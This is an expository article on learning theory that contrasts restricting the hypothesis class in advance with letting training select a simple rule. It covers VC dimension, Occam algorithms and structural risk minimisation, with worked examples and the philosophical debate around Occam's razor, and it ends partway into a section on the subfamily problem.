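# Ex ante and ex post simplicity in learning: restricting the hypothesis class compared with letting training select a simple rule

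## Two places where simplicity can enter learning

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, such as a rule for telling spam from ordinary email, instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Many rules fit all the examples but disagree on other cases, so the learner needs another reason to choose one. An old suggestion is to prefer simple rules, a principle usually called Occam's razor.

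That preference can act at two points. In ex ante simplicity, the designer of a learner restricts the hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner may return, to simple rules before any data arrive. In ex post simplicity, the designer permits almost any rule and relies on training to pick a simple one. Simplicity is then a property of the rule that training selects, even if the hypothesis class is enormous.

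Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a standard example from image recognition. Engineers restrict a general neural network in advance by deleting some of its connections and forcing others to share a single value, so that the network treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Wilson's alternative keeps every connection and adds a mild pressure towards the same behaviour, which the data can override.

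The phrases "ex ante" and "ex post" are plain descriptions, not technical terms. The nearest established terms are "restriction bias" and "preference bias", and Wilson calls the second "soft inductive bias". The match is imperfect because a learner has a preference bias before it sees any examples, whereas ex post simplicity is a property of the rule that training produces.

The distinction between the two kinds of simplicity matters because classical learning theory bases its guarantees on the hypothesis class. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe the problem this creates for modern neural networks, which predict well even though they use classes so large that the classical guarantees become empty. Proposed explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual rule, but it is disputed whether any theorem supports that appeal.

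### Rules, samples and errors

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, begins with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the label is 1 for tasty and 0 for not. A hypothesis, or rule, is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including those of papayas nobody has picked yet. The sample is the finite list of papayas the newcomer has tasted, each with its label, and m is its length.

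The theory then assumes that a fixed probability distribution, unknown to the learner, generates the papayas and their labels, and that every example, past or future, is drawn independently from it. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, warns that any real use of the theory depends on how well the problem fits this description. For example, a newcomer who tastes fruit at one market and shops at another is no longer drawing from a single distribution.

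Given the assumption, every rule has two error rates. Its training error is the share of the sample that it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it is wrong on a new draw from the source. The goal is a low true risk, but the learner can compute only the training error.

In empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the most basic way of learning, the designer chooses a hypothesis class before seeing the data, and the learner returns any rule in the class with the lowest training error. For papayas, the class might be all rules that label a papaya "tasty" if its colour and softness fall inside some rectangle and "not tasty" otherwise.

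The law of large numbers implies that a single rule chosen before seeing the sample will probably have a training error close to its true risk, if the sample is large enough. With 200 examples, the chance that the two differ by more than ten percentage points is below 4%. But a learner chooses its rule because it fits the sample, and with enough candidates, some bad rule will fit by luck.

ERM requires a stronger property, uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true risk for every rule in the class at once. More exactly, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there must be a sample size, the same for every data source, beyond which all the gaps between training error and true risk are at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

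The true risk of the rule that ERM returns is at most its training error plus ε. Because ERM minimises training error, this training error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most the best rule's true risk plus ε. The true risk of ERM's rule is therefore within 2ε of the best rule's, even if no one knows which rule is best.

### The VC dimension and the fundamental theorem

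Whether a class has this property depends on its capacity, which is how many different labellings it can fit. A class shatters a finite set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the set, it contains a rule that produces that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, the dimension is infinite.

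Rules on a line that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because none of them can assign 0 to the left point and 1 to the right one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes can shatter some sets of four points but no set of five. From any five points, we can pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest. Any rectangle that contains the picked points contains all five, so no rectangle can exclude only a point that was not picked.

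In both cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this does not hold in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also describe a class of sine waves with one parameter, the frequency, whose VC dimension is infinite. A wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

The central result of the field, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, is that a class of yes-or-no rules has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis established the link in 1971. The theorem also has a quantitative form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true risk is, for every rule in the class, at most a constant times

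√((VCdim + log(1/δ)) / m).

A lower VC dimension therefore gives a tighter guarantee from the same data. This is the classical reason for keeping the hypothesis class simple, but a simpler class may leave out every good rule.

The theorem holds for every possible source, so its guarantee has to cover the least favourable one. It also covers any ERM learner, however that learner chooses among rules that fit equally well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a sequel with the same main title, remarks in a footnote that ERM is "not quite an algorithm" because its definition leaves these ties open. The analysis can ignore how ties are broken, and this generality is a strength for the classical theory.

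### Two learners with one class

Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, and the hypothesis class contains every function from these strings to 0 or 1. There are 2^1024 such functions, or roughly 10^308. The class can produce any labelling of the inputs, so its VC dimension is 1,024, the highest possible here. The source picks strings uniformly at random and labels each one with its own first bit, without noise. Two learners each receive the same 200 examples.

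Learner A returns the shortest formula that agrees with the sample. Its formulas use names for the ten bits, the constants 0 and 1, and the words "and", "or" and "not". A formula's length is its number of symbols. The formula "first bit" has length one and fits the sample. The other nine bits and the two constants also have length one, and each of these eleven formulas agrees with all 200 random examples with probability 2^−200. Learner A therefore returns the right rule, with true risk 0, except with probability less than 10^−59.

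Learner B memorises. It gives the recorded label for any string in the sample and answers 0 for all others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same rule to show how ERM can fail. ERM can validly output this rule because its training error is zero, the lowest possible. The 200 draws contain some repeats, so they cover about 182 distinct strings and leave about 842 unseen. Half of the unseen strings begin with a 1, and Learner B gets all of those wrong. Its true risk is therefore about 421/1,024, or 0.41, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

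Learner A also needs far fewer examples than Learner B. After ten examples, Learner A returns the right rule about 99% of the time. Learner B needs about 4,000 to bring its true risk down to 1%, because it learns nothing about a string until that string appears among the examples.

The VC guarantee is the same for both. With δ at 5%, the error term is √((1,024 + 3)/200), or about 2.27, before multiplying by the constant. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. A smaller constant would not make it useful, because for any sample the class also contains a rule that matches all 200 examples and gets every unseen string wrong. The sample covers at most 200 strings, so this rule has a true risk of at least 824/1,024, or 0.80, despite zero training error. Any bound that covers every rule in the class must be at least that large. Since 1,024 is finite, the theorem still guarantees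 uniform convergence as the sample grows, but 200 examples are far too few.

### Ties

The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class. Learners A and B have the same class, so they have the same VC dimension and the same value for any bound that depends only on the class, the sample size and δ. Calculating the VC dimension more precisely could not distinguish a true risk of 0 from one of 0.41 here.

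ERM does not separate them either. About 842 strings are unlabelled after training, and the class contains a rule with zero training error for each way of labelling them. ERM permits any of these roughly 10^253 rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that anyone using ERM must also choose which rules to consider and how to break ties among those that fit equally well. Ex ante simplicity enters through the choice of which rules to consider. In this example, ex post simplicity enters only through the tie-breaking, which the classical analysis deliberately leaves open.

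A small class can also consist of complex rules. Suppose a class contains only twelve rules, each a table of 1,024 labels filled in by tossing coins. Each rule is about as complicated as a rule on these inputs can be. But the class has a VC dimension of at most 3, because shattering four inputs takes sixteen different rules, so it benefits fully from the theorem. As Sterkenburg stresses, capacity applies to classes and does not measure the simplicity of individual rules.

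The theory still holds in this example. Suppose the source had assigned each of the 1,024 strings a fixed label by coin toss. Learner A would still find the shortest formula that fits, but that formula would be right on half of the unseen strings on average, so its average true risk would also be 0.41. More generally, an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows that for a class of VC dimension d and a sample of size m, every learner has some source on which its expected true risk exceeds the best in the class by at least (d − m)/2d. With d = 1,024 and m = 200, this bound is 0.40, and it applies to Learner A too.

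So the vacuous bound accurately describes what 200 examples can guarantee across all sources. Learner A succeeds because this particular source happens to follow a rule with a short formula. Any measure that reflects A's success must therefore depend on something besides the class: the rule A returned, its order of preference among rules, the sample, or an assumption about the source.

### Redrawing, ranking or weighting the class

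One might object that Learner A never effectively had the whole class to choose from. It tries the twelve one-symbol formulas first, and on this source it never needs a longer one, since "first bit" always fits. If the designer had allowed only those twelve, the VC dimension would have been 3 and the error term about 0.17. The learner would have returned the same rule, but with a useful guarantee (if the constant is not too large). Perhaps, then, ex post simplicity is only ex ante simplicity with a badly chosen class, and the theory would apply if the class were chosen better.

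The error term is valid only if the designer fixes the class before seeing the data. Otherwise, one could wait for Learner B to return a rule and then define its class as that rule alone. That class has VC dimension 0, which gives an error term of about 0.12, but the actual gap between training error and true risk is 0.41.

A valid redrawing of the class needs a criterion that does not depend on how training turned out. Herbrich and Williamson (2002), in *Algorithmic Luckiness*, proposed counting only the rules that a given learning algorithm could have returned, instead of every rule in its class. The crudest version of this idea gives no useful error bound for Learner A. Since A can fit any labels, the rules it might return from samples of 200 shatter every set of 200 strings, so their VC dimension is at least 200 and the error term is at least 1. Herbrich and Williamson's own measure is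 subtler and also uses luck in the sample, which suggests that a successful redrawing would have to get its extra information from the sample.

Without removing any rules, the designer can arrange the class in advance as a ranked sequence of smaller classes, each with its own guarantee. Alternatively, the designer can assign weights to the individual rules (a prior) and accept a guarantee that is tight for rules with high weights and loose for the rest.

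Wilson argues that the VC dimension fails for large neural networks because it penalises the size of the whole hypothesis class. He thinks bounds with a prior avoid this problem because they depend on the prior weight of the rule that training returns, regardless of how many other rules the class contains. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only when the prior happens to favour rules that fit the data, which is an assumption about the learning problem that the theorem does not supply. Both sides accept the bounds and disagree only about whether such a bound explains why a learner succeeds or merely shows that its designer chose a prior that happened to suit the problem.

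We can examine the dispute through concrete learners by asking what the designer of each one fixed before seeing the data, what training selected afterwards, and which measure, if any, distinguishes the selected rule from a bad rule in the same class.

For Learner A, the designer fixed the class of all functions and a language for formulas, with shorter formulas first. Training selected "first bit". Formula length separates this rule from Learner B's. A's rule takes one symbol, while B's takes about 2,200 if the memorised strings labelled 1 are written out bit by bit. But length depends on the language. B's table would be as short as A's rule in a language that gave it its own symbol, and the fundamental theorem does not connect a formula's length to its true risk.

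## Short rules fixed in advance: Occam algorithms

A formula's length bears on its true risk if the designer fixes the language and a limit on length before the data arrive. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved a theorem to this effect in *Occam's razor* (1987). They used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning setting, which Leslie Valiant had introduced three years earlier. In this setting, some rule in the class labels every example correctly, with no noise. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule with low true risk in reasonable computing time.

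An Occam algorithm returns a rule that fits the whole sample and is much shorter than the sample. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) gives the exact conditions. Every rule is written in bits in some fixed language. Let ℓ be the length of the source's rule and m the number of examples. For some constants c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner must return a rule of at most ℓ^c · m^α bits that agrees with every example. Its running time must be polynomial in the sample's length.

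The condition that α is below 1 is important because it forces the description to grow more slowly than the sample, so with enough data the learner has compressed m labels into far fewer than m bits. In the chapter *Occam's Razor* of their 1994 textbook, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani contrast this with storing the sample in a table, as Learner B, the memoriser, does. For inputs of n bits, a table takes n + 1 bits per example, so α would have to be 1. Learner A easily meets the length condition, because the shortest formula that fits is never longer than the source's own. But its search for that formula may take too long.

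Because of that difficulty, the definition allows rules much longer than the shortest one. In a 1989 sequel, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of a source that labels a point 1 if it lies in any of several rectangles. Finding the fewest rectangles that cover all the 1s and none of the 0s is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time. A greedy method repeatedly picks the rectangle that covers the most remaining 1s. It uses at most s ln p + 1 rectangles, where s is the smallest possible number and p is the number of points labelled 1, and this is few enough for the theorem to apply. If five rectangles would do for 1,000 such points, the greedy method uses at most 35.

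### Counting the rules that fit by luck

The proof takes a few lines. Call a rule bad if its true risk is above ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. If the designer allowed N rules, at most N of them are bad, so the probability that any bad rule fits the whole sample is at most N(1 − ε)^m. Since (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−εm), this probability is no more than δ whenever

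m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule still fitting the sample has a true risk of at most ε. The learner can then return any of them.

Suppose each rule has a 20-bit description, so N is at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, and ε and δ are both 0.05. Then ln N is about 13.9 and ln(1/δ) about 3.0, and the formula gives 338 examples. A single rule with a true risk of 5% would fit 338 random examples with probability about 3 in 100 million. Summing this over a million such rules gives about 3%. After only 200 examples, the same sum is about 37, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

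Each further bit of length doubles the number of rules but adds only about 14 examples, so 40-bit rules need 615. The definition also lets the learner return a rule longer than the source's, which can raise the number of examples needed much more. If the source's rule takes 20 bits and the learner may return anything up to 20√m bits, the list of permitted rules grows with the sample, and the learner needs about 77,000 examples. At that size, it compresses 77,000 labels into roughly 5,550 bits. As α approaches 1, the required sample size in Kearns and Vazirani's version of the theorem goes to infinity.

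The bound is much tighter than the general VC guarantee because it assumes a perfect fit to noiseless data. For 200 examples and a class containing only the twelve one-symbol formulas, the VC error term was about 0.17 before being multiplied by an unknown constant. The counting bound puts the true risk at no more than 0.027 and has no such constant.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested a cap of this kind on functions of seven bits. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression scheme could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. One learner was trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and picked at random among the functions that fitted the sample and did not exceed the cap. When the cap was below the complexity of the source's function, the learner typically could not fit the sample. Its error on the remaining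 inputs was lowest when the cap equalled that complexity. Above that point the error grew linearly with the cap, as does the counting bound, because ln N is roughly proportional to the permitted length.

### What a learner could have returned

The counting argument doesn't work for infinite classes, such as all rules on a line that output 1 inside some finite collection of intervals and 0 elsewhere. This class also has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough for every source. But a learner can still do well by sorting the examples, finding each unbroken run of 1s and drawing the smallest interval around it. It never uses more intervals than the source does, and the rules with at most s intervals have a VC dimension of only 2s. A finite number of examples is therefore enough for any source, though that number grows with s. For a source with three intervals, Blumer and colleagues'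 bound is about 7,700 examples at ε = δ = 0.05.

To cover such cases, they defined the effective hypothesis space of a learner. It contains every rule the learner could return when given m examples labelled by a rule of complexity at most s. Complexity can be any suitable measure, such as the number of intervals or bits. In the 1989 version, a learner is an Occam algorithm if the VC dimension of this set is at most p(s) · m^α, where p is a polynomial and α is again below 1. Blumer and colleagues proved that every such learner succeeds in Valiant's sense.

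This was an attempt, thirteen years before Herbrich and Williamson's, to count only the rules that an algorithm can produce. It works better than the crude version that failed for Learner A because it also limits the complexity of the source. If the source follows one of the twelve one-symbol formulas, Learner A returns one of those twelve whatever the sample, so its effective hypothesis space has a VC dimension of 3. If the source labels every string 1, Learner B returns a rule that outputs 1 on exactly the strings it has seen, and with 200 examples those could be any set of up to 200 strings. Together with the rule that always outputs 0, these rules shatter every set of 200 strings. The VC dimension of Learner B's space is therefore 200, and it grows in proportion to the sample size.

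So one capacity measure distinguishes the two learners even though they share a hypothesis class. It also depends on Learner A's order of preference and on an assumption about the source.

The measure still does not distinguish between individual rules. "First bit" and "fourth bit" have the same bound because both belong to Learner A's effective hypothesis space. Here the designer fixes a language and an order of preference, and training selects a short rule that fits the examples. Only the examples distinguish that rule from a bad one of the same length.

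### Short rules and few rules

The counting proof uses shortness only once, to show that the permitted rules are few. Judea Pearl had used similar reasoning in 1978 to link simplicity to credibility. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Pearl wrote that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis" and that an arbitrary set with equally many rules would have given identical results. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) applies the point to very long programs, which get the same bound if there are few enough of them.

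The same goes for coin-toss tables like the twelve described earlier. If 2^20 of them replace the 2^20 short rules, the bound still requires 338 examples. But if the source labels strings by their first bit, it is practically certain that none of the million tables will fit even 200 examples. The guarantee is valid, but the learner never finds a rule to which it applies. Counting rules can't show whether short ones are more likely than others to fit, because that depends on the source.

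Daniel Herrmann turned Pearl's observation into a critique in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). As Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarise it, Herrmann argues that nobody can know in advance whether the source's rule is among the short ones. The proof would then need a hidden assumption that any sufficiently large selection of rules contains one close enough to the source's rule to fit the sample. Given that assumption, the learner could just as well search an equally large set of the most complex rules. Herrmann calls this an "Anti-Occam" algorithm and shows that it needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm.

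Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that this is a misreading of the definition. An Occam algorithm may return rules of up to ℓ^c · m^α bits, which is never less than ℓ, so its effective hypothesis space always includes the source's own rule and no similarity assumption is needed. They also argue that "the most complex rules" is not a well-defined set. Any formula can be padded without limit ("first bit and first bit and first bit"), so there is no longest description to start from. Keeping only the shortest description of each rule would remove the padding, but finding the shortest is NP-hard for some classes.

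Even if we assume a ranking without padding, a learner that starts from the most complex rules has to admit nearly every longer rule to be sure of including a source rule of unknown but modest length. On strings of 10 bits, that means close to 2^1024 rules, for which the counting bound gives about 14,300 examples, although only 1,024 different inputs exist. A learner that starts from the shortest rules can raise the length limit one step at a time until some rule fits, and the list stays small if the source's rule is short.

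Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend Occam algorithms as "a pragmatic base for practical algorithms" and agree with Herrmann that these algorithms do not justify Occam's razor as a guide to truth. They accept that any other discrete ranking with a lowest value could replace length. They also concede that the flaws in the Anti-Occam construction do not refute Herrmann's general case, since the same proof applies to many other small sets of rules. The 1987 paper contains a more ambitious-sounding claim, that Occam's razor "produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations". Keinath-Esmail and Louis class such passages as "decorative prose".

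Herrmann also complained that the theorem's converse, that every learnable class has an Occam algorithm, would be more interesting. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990, for classes that are closed under exception lists. Roughly, this means that changing a rule's labels on a finite list of inputs gives another rule in the class. A learner that is nearly always right can then fit its sample exactly by adding a short list of corrections. In Board and Pitt's construction, the length of the returned rule depended on the failure probability δ. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. The result shows that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes, but not that it beats other learners.

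### Description length and capacity

Description length depends on the language, and the counting bound does not change that. A different language gives 20-bit descriptions to a different million rules, but the bound holds for whichever language the designer chooses before seeing the data. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one language over another.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis think this dependence reflects something real about learning, because the language affects how hard the search is. One example is the class of formulas that join up to three groups with "or", where each group joins conditions with "and". Finding a formula of this form that fits a given sample is NP-hard. But every such formula is equivalent to one that joins groups with "and", where each group joins at most three conditions with "or", and an efficient algorithm can find a fitting formula of this second form.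 Since the second form can also express additional rules, the learner saves computing time by using a larger class, which counts against simply allowing as few rules as possible.

Capacity, as Sterkenburg notes, stays the same however anyone writes the rules down. Language matters again only if someone redescribes the inputs themselves.

Capacity can, however, differ from other ideas of simplicity. The standard example is the class of sine waves with one parameter, the frequency a, where each rule outputs 1 if sin(ax) is positive and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of this class is infinite because, however many of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on we take, some frequency produces any labels we choose for them. For the first three points, that frequency is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first label is 0, 100 if the second is 0, and 1,000 if the third is 0. The labels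 0, 1 and 0 therefore give a frequency of 1,011π.

At the first point, ax is 101.1π. Sine repeats every 2π, so this is equivalent to 1.1π, where sine is negative and the label is 0. At the second point, ax is 10.11π, which is equivalent to 0.11π, where sine is positive. At the third, ax is 1.011π, where sine is negative again. The same method produces any labels for any number of such points (0.0001 and so on), so the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

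The digits of the frequency store the labels. One parameter of unlimited precision can hold as much information as a table, and writing it out takes about one more digit for each additional example. A learner that fitted samples this way would fail the length condition for Occam algorithms, just as a memoriser does. In this example, description length in bits agrees with capacity, while the number of parameters is misleading.

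Pedro Domingos used the sine waves in 1999 to argue that the VC dimension does not measure simplicity, since a class with one parameter is surely simple. Vapnik, who took Occam's razor to be a preference for few parameters, suggested instead that statistical learning theory should perhaps discard the razor. Sterkenburg answers that a class able to fit almost any data is, from another natural point of view, as complex as a class can be. This answer requires only that the VC dimension be a reasonable measure of simplicity, not the only one.

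### Sterkenburg's core argument

From this, Sterkenburg builds what the 2024 paper calls the core argument for simplicity in statistical learning theory. Its first premise is that a class with a lower VC dimension is simpler, in a reasonable sense that does not depend on how anyone describes its rules. Its second is that, by the fundamental theorem, such a class gives ERM a stronger guarantee. A designer who wants that guarantee therefore has a reason to keep the hypothesis class simple.

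This is a means-ends argument. It recommends a simple class as a means to a guarantee, without assuming that the world is simple or that true rules tend to be short. It therefore withstands Domingos's objection that for every problem on which a simpler rule predicts better, there is another on which it predicts worse. Sterkenburg accepts this point, and also that the theory provides no way to choose among small classes. The guarantee is relative to a class, which the designer has to choose based on existing beliefs about the problem. Sterkenburg defends this starting point by appealing to a pragmatist tradition in philosophy, which holds that inquiry always begins from existing beliefs and that the useful question is how to improve them.

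Without such beliefs, the argument would also justify using the simplest possible class, which contains a single rule and has VC dimension 0. ERM always finds the best rule in this class because there is only one. If that rule labels every string 0 and the source labels strings by their first bit, the learner will be wrong half the time, even though it is guaranteed to do as well as its class allows.

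The true risk of a learner's rule is the risk of the best rule in its class plus the added risk from failing to find that rule. For the one-rule class, these terms are 0.50 and 0. For the class of all functions, they are 0 and, with Learner B and 200 examples, 0.41. For the twelve one-symbol formulas, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 0.027 with 95% probability, but only because the class happens to contain "first bit". The core argument concerns only the second term. Prior knowledge keeps the first term low, so Sterkenburg advises making the class as simple as that knowledge permits.

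The resulting norm applies to the designer's assumptions, and it gives no reason to prefer the simpler of two rules in the class that fit the sample equally well. Strictly, the guarantee concerns how often the method succeeds over repeated samples, not the particular rule that training returns, and Sterkenburg warns that it is easy to misread as a claim about one result. The argument therefore supports ex ante simplicity but not ex post simplicity.

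It is also of little use to a designer whose knowledge is too weak to justify any small class. Sterkenburg regards this as a serious restriction if such cases are common. The 2024 paper's remedy is to rank many classes in advance and let the learner trade fit for simplicity among them, so that training error provides part of the check that prior knowledge cannot.

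## Polynomials of any degree: structural risk minimisation

Polynomials are a standard example of a problem where the designer may not know how large a class to allow. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and a rule outputs 1 wherever some polynomial is positive and 0 elsewhere. A polynomial of degree n crosses zero at most n times, so the label changes at most n times along the line. Rules of degree up to n can match any labelling of n + 1 points. They fail on n + 2 points with alternating labels, because that takes n + 1 changes. Their VC dimension is therefore n + 1.

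If the designer sets no limit on the degree, some polynomial matches any labels on any finite set of points. So the class of all polynomial rules has infinite VC dimension, and the fundamental theorem gives no guarantee for it. Limiting the degree restores the guarantee, but a low limit may exclude every good rule, and a high one weakens the guarantee. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation (SRM), which postpones the choice of limit. The designer ranks the classes before seeing the data, and the learner chooses among them afterwards.

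### Ranking the classes in advance

Let H_n be the class of polynomial rules of degree at most n, so each class contains the one before it. The designer gives each class a positive weight w(n), and the weights must add up to at most 1. One option is w(n) = 2^−n, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

The weights share out the permitted failure probability δ. For each class, the designer applies the fundamental theorem with failure probability w(n)δ in place of δ. Over all the classes, these probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ every guarantee holds at once, and for every n and every rule in H_n the gap between training error and true risk is at most a constant times

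√((VCdim(H_n) + log(1/w(n)) + log(1/δ)) / m).

This is the generalised uniform convergence theorem. In the original theorem, one error term applies to the whole class. Here the error term grows with the degree of the polynomial, so no sample is large enough to make it small for all polynomials at once.

SRM adds the error term to each rule's training error as a penalty and returns the rule with the lowest total. A rule that belongs to several classes gets the smallest of their penalties. The table shows the totals for invented training errors, with weights of 2^−n, δ at 5% and the unknown constant set to 1.

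| Degree | Lowest training error | Total with 1,000 examples | Total with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.155 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.175 | 0.076 |

With 1,000 examples, SRM chooses the cubic over the polynomial of degree 10, even though the cubic makes twice as many mistakes on the sample. With 10,000 examples, the penalties are about a third as large, and SRM chooses the polynomial of degree 10 because it fits better. SRM can never choose a class whose penalty is above 1, so with 1,000 examples it rules out every degree from 589 upwards. For any sample, then, SRM chooses among finitely many classes.

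The ranking is fixed ex ante, but training determines the degree. The penalty also distinguishes between rules that the VC dimension of the whole class cannot, such as a straight cut-off and a polynomial of degree 500 that both fit the sample. It doesn't distinguish between two cubics with the same training error.

At the other extreme, the designer can put every rule in a class of its own, so that the penalty depends on the rule's weight and no longer on capacity. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this version minimum description length. A rule with a description of L bits gets the weight 2^−L, and these weights add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. The penalty is at most √((L + ln(2/δ)) / 2m). With 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, it comes to 0.11 for a 20-bit rule and 0.32 for a 200-bit rule. This extends the counting bound for short rules to noisy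 data and to descriptions of any length. A designer could rank all computer programs this way, though searching through them would take impossibly long.

### Returning the first rule that fits

Without noise, the learner needs only a ranking, with no penalty. The argument is easiest to follow for polynomials with whole-number coefficients. These still have infinite VC dimension, but the designer can arrange them in a single list.

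Suppose the source labels every example with the rule at position k. The learner goes down the list and returns the first rule that fits the whole sample. It never goes past position k, because the rule there is sure to fit. So only the rules before k can mislead it, and there are at most k − 1 of those. The counting argument for short rules therefore applies with k in place of the number of permitted rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's true risk is at most ε whenever

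m ≥ (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the learner needs 199 examples if the source's rule is in position 1,000 and 337 if it is in position 1,000,000. The infinitely many rules after it do not affect these numbers.

The argument also works for polynomials with arbitrary coefficients if the learner raises the degree until some polynomial fits. If the source's polynomial has degree k, the learner stops at degree k or lower, so its rule belongs to a class of VC dimension k + 1. Blumer and colleagues' bound gives about 5,100 examples for a cubic source and 14,100 for a source of degree 10.

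No single number of examples is enough for every k, so this is weaker than ordinary PAC learning, where the sample size depends only on ε and δ. The weaker property is called nonuniform learnability. A learner has it for a class if, for every rule h in the class and every ε and δ, the learner will with probability at least 1 − δ choose a rule whose true risk is at most h's plus ε, given enough examples. The number of examples needed may depend on h, ε and δ, but not on the source. The definition allows for noise.

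A class of yes-or-no rules is nonuniformly learnable if and only if it is the union of a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension, and SRM learns every such class. SRM needs more examples than a designer who knew the right class in advance would need, but the number of extra examples grows only with the logarithm of that class's place in the sequence.

Even so, if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no sequence of classes, each with finite VC dimension, covers all functions. We can assign each class a finite set of inputs larger than its VC dimension, with no overlap between the sets. Each class then misses at least one labelling of its own set. A function that matches a missing labelling on every set therefore belongs to none of the classes.

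Nonuniform learnability also has a practical drawback. Nobody knows the source's position in the ranking, so the designer can't say in advance how many examples are enough. The designer can, however, put a limit on the true risk after training. Suppose the polynomial at position j in the list has weight 1/(j(j + 1)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample has a true risk of at most (ln(j(j + 1)) + ln(1/δ)) / m, where j is the rule's position and m is the number of examples. If the learner finds its rule at position 1,000 after 338 examples, this limit is just under 5% for δ = 0.05.

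### What noise changes

The noiseless argument depends on the source's own rule fitting the sample. Suppose the source uses a simple cut-off on the line but flips each label with probability 1/3. Neighbouring points then have different labels about four times in nine. Among 1,000 points the label changes about 444 times, so a learner that raises the degree until a rule fits the sample will pass over the correct rule at degree 1 and stop at around degree 444. If its rule changes label midway between neighbours, its true risk is about 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the cut-off. SRM avoids this because, with the same settings as in the table, its total for the cut-off is about 0.41, while the penalty alone at degree 444 is 0.87.

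Sterkenburg's 2026 paper includes a theorem that if a class has infinite VC dimension, no learner that only minimises training error can learn the class nonuniformly, however it breaks ties among the rules that fit best.

For each large sample size m, the proof constructs a bad source, starting from any rule h in the class. Because the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters some set of 2m inputs. The source draws uniformly from these inputs and gives each draw h's label with probability 2/3 and the opposite label with probability 1/3. The true risk of h is then 1/3, and no rule can do better.

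In a sample of m draws, about 61% land on an input that turns up only once, and about a third of those have the wrong label. The class can produce any labels on these inputs, so a rule with the lowest possible training error must reproduce every wrong label. On each of the mislabelled inputs, the rule errs with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for h. On average this adds at least 3.4 percentage points to the true risk. Sterkenburg states the result as a probability above 1/45 that the learner's true risk exceeds h's by at least 1/48. No sample size can work for h against every source, because for any larger sample there is another bad source on a larger shattered set.

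The theorem concerns the worst source at each sample size. Some learners that fit noise exactly still predict well on particular sources, but a learner with a guarantee that covers all sources must sometimes accept a worse fit to the data than the best one available.

SRM has such a guarantee, in two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the rule it selects is at most the training error plus the penalty, a limit the designer can calculate after training. The true risk is also at most that of the best rule in the whole ranking plus twice the penalty for that rule's class. The designer cannot calculate this second limit because the best rule is unknown.

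Sterkenburg bases a second means-ends argument on these guarantees. A designer who knows too little to justify a small class should still want the guarantees. To get them for a large class, the learner must trade fit for simplicity, meaning the low capacity of the classes near the start of the ranking. Sterkenburg admits that the mathematics does not fully establish that this trade is necessary. The theorem rules out learners that only minimise training error, but another method without an explicit penalty might have similar guarantees. Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation, in which the learner repeatedly sets aside part of the sample to test candidate rules, as a possible example.

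### Rankings written after the fact

The advice to trade fit for simplicity can seem empty, because someone could rank the classes after seeing the data. They could find a polynomial of very high degree that fits the data perfectly, put it in a class by itself and rank that class first. SRM would then select that polynomial without giving up any fit. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised this difficulty, called the subfamily problem, in 1994 for a related statistical method.

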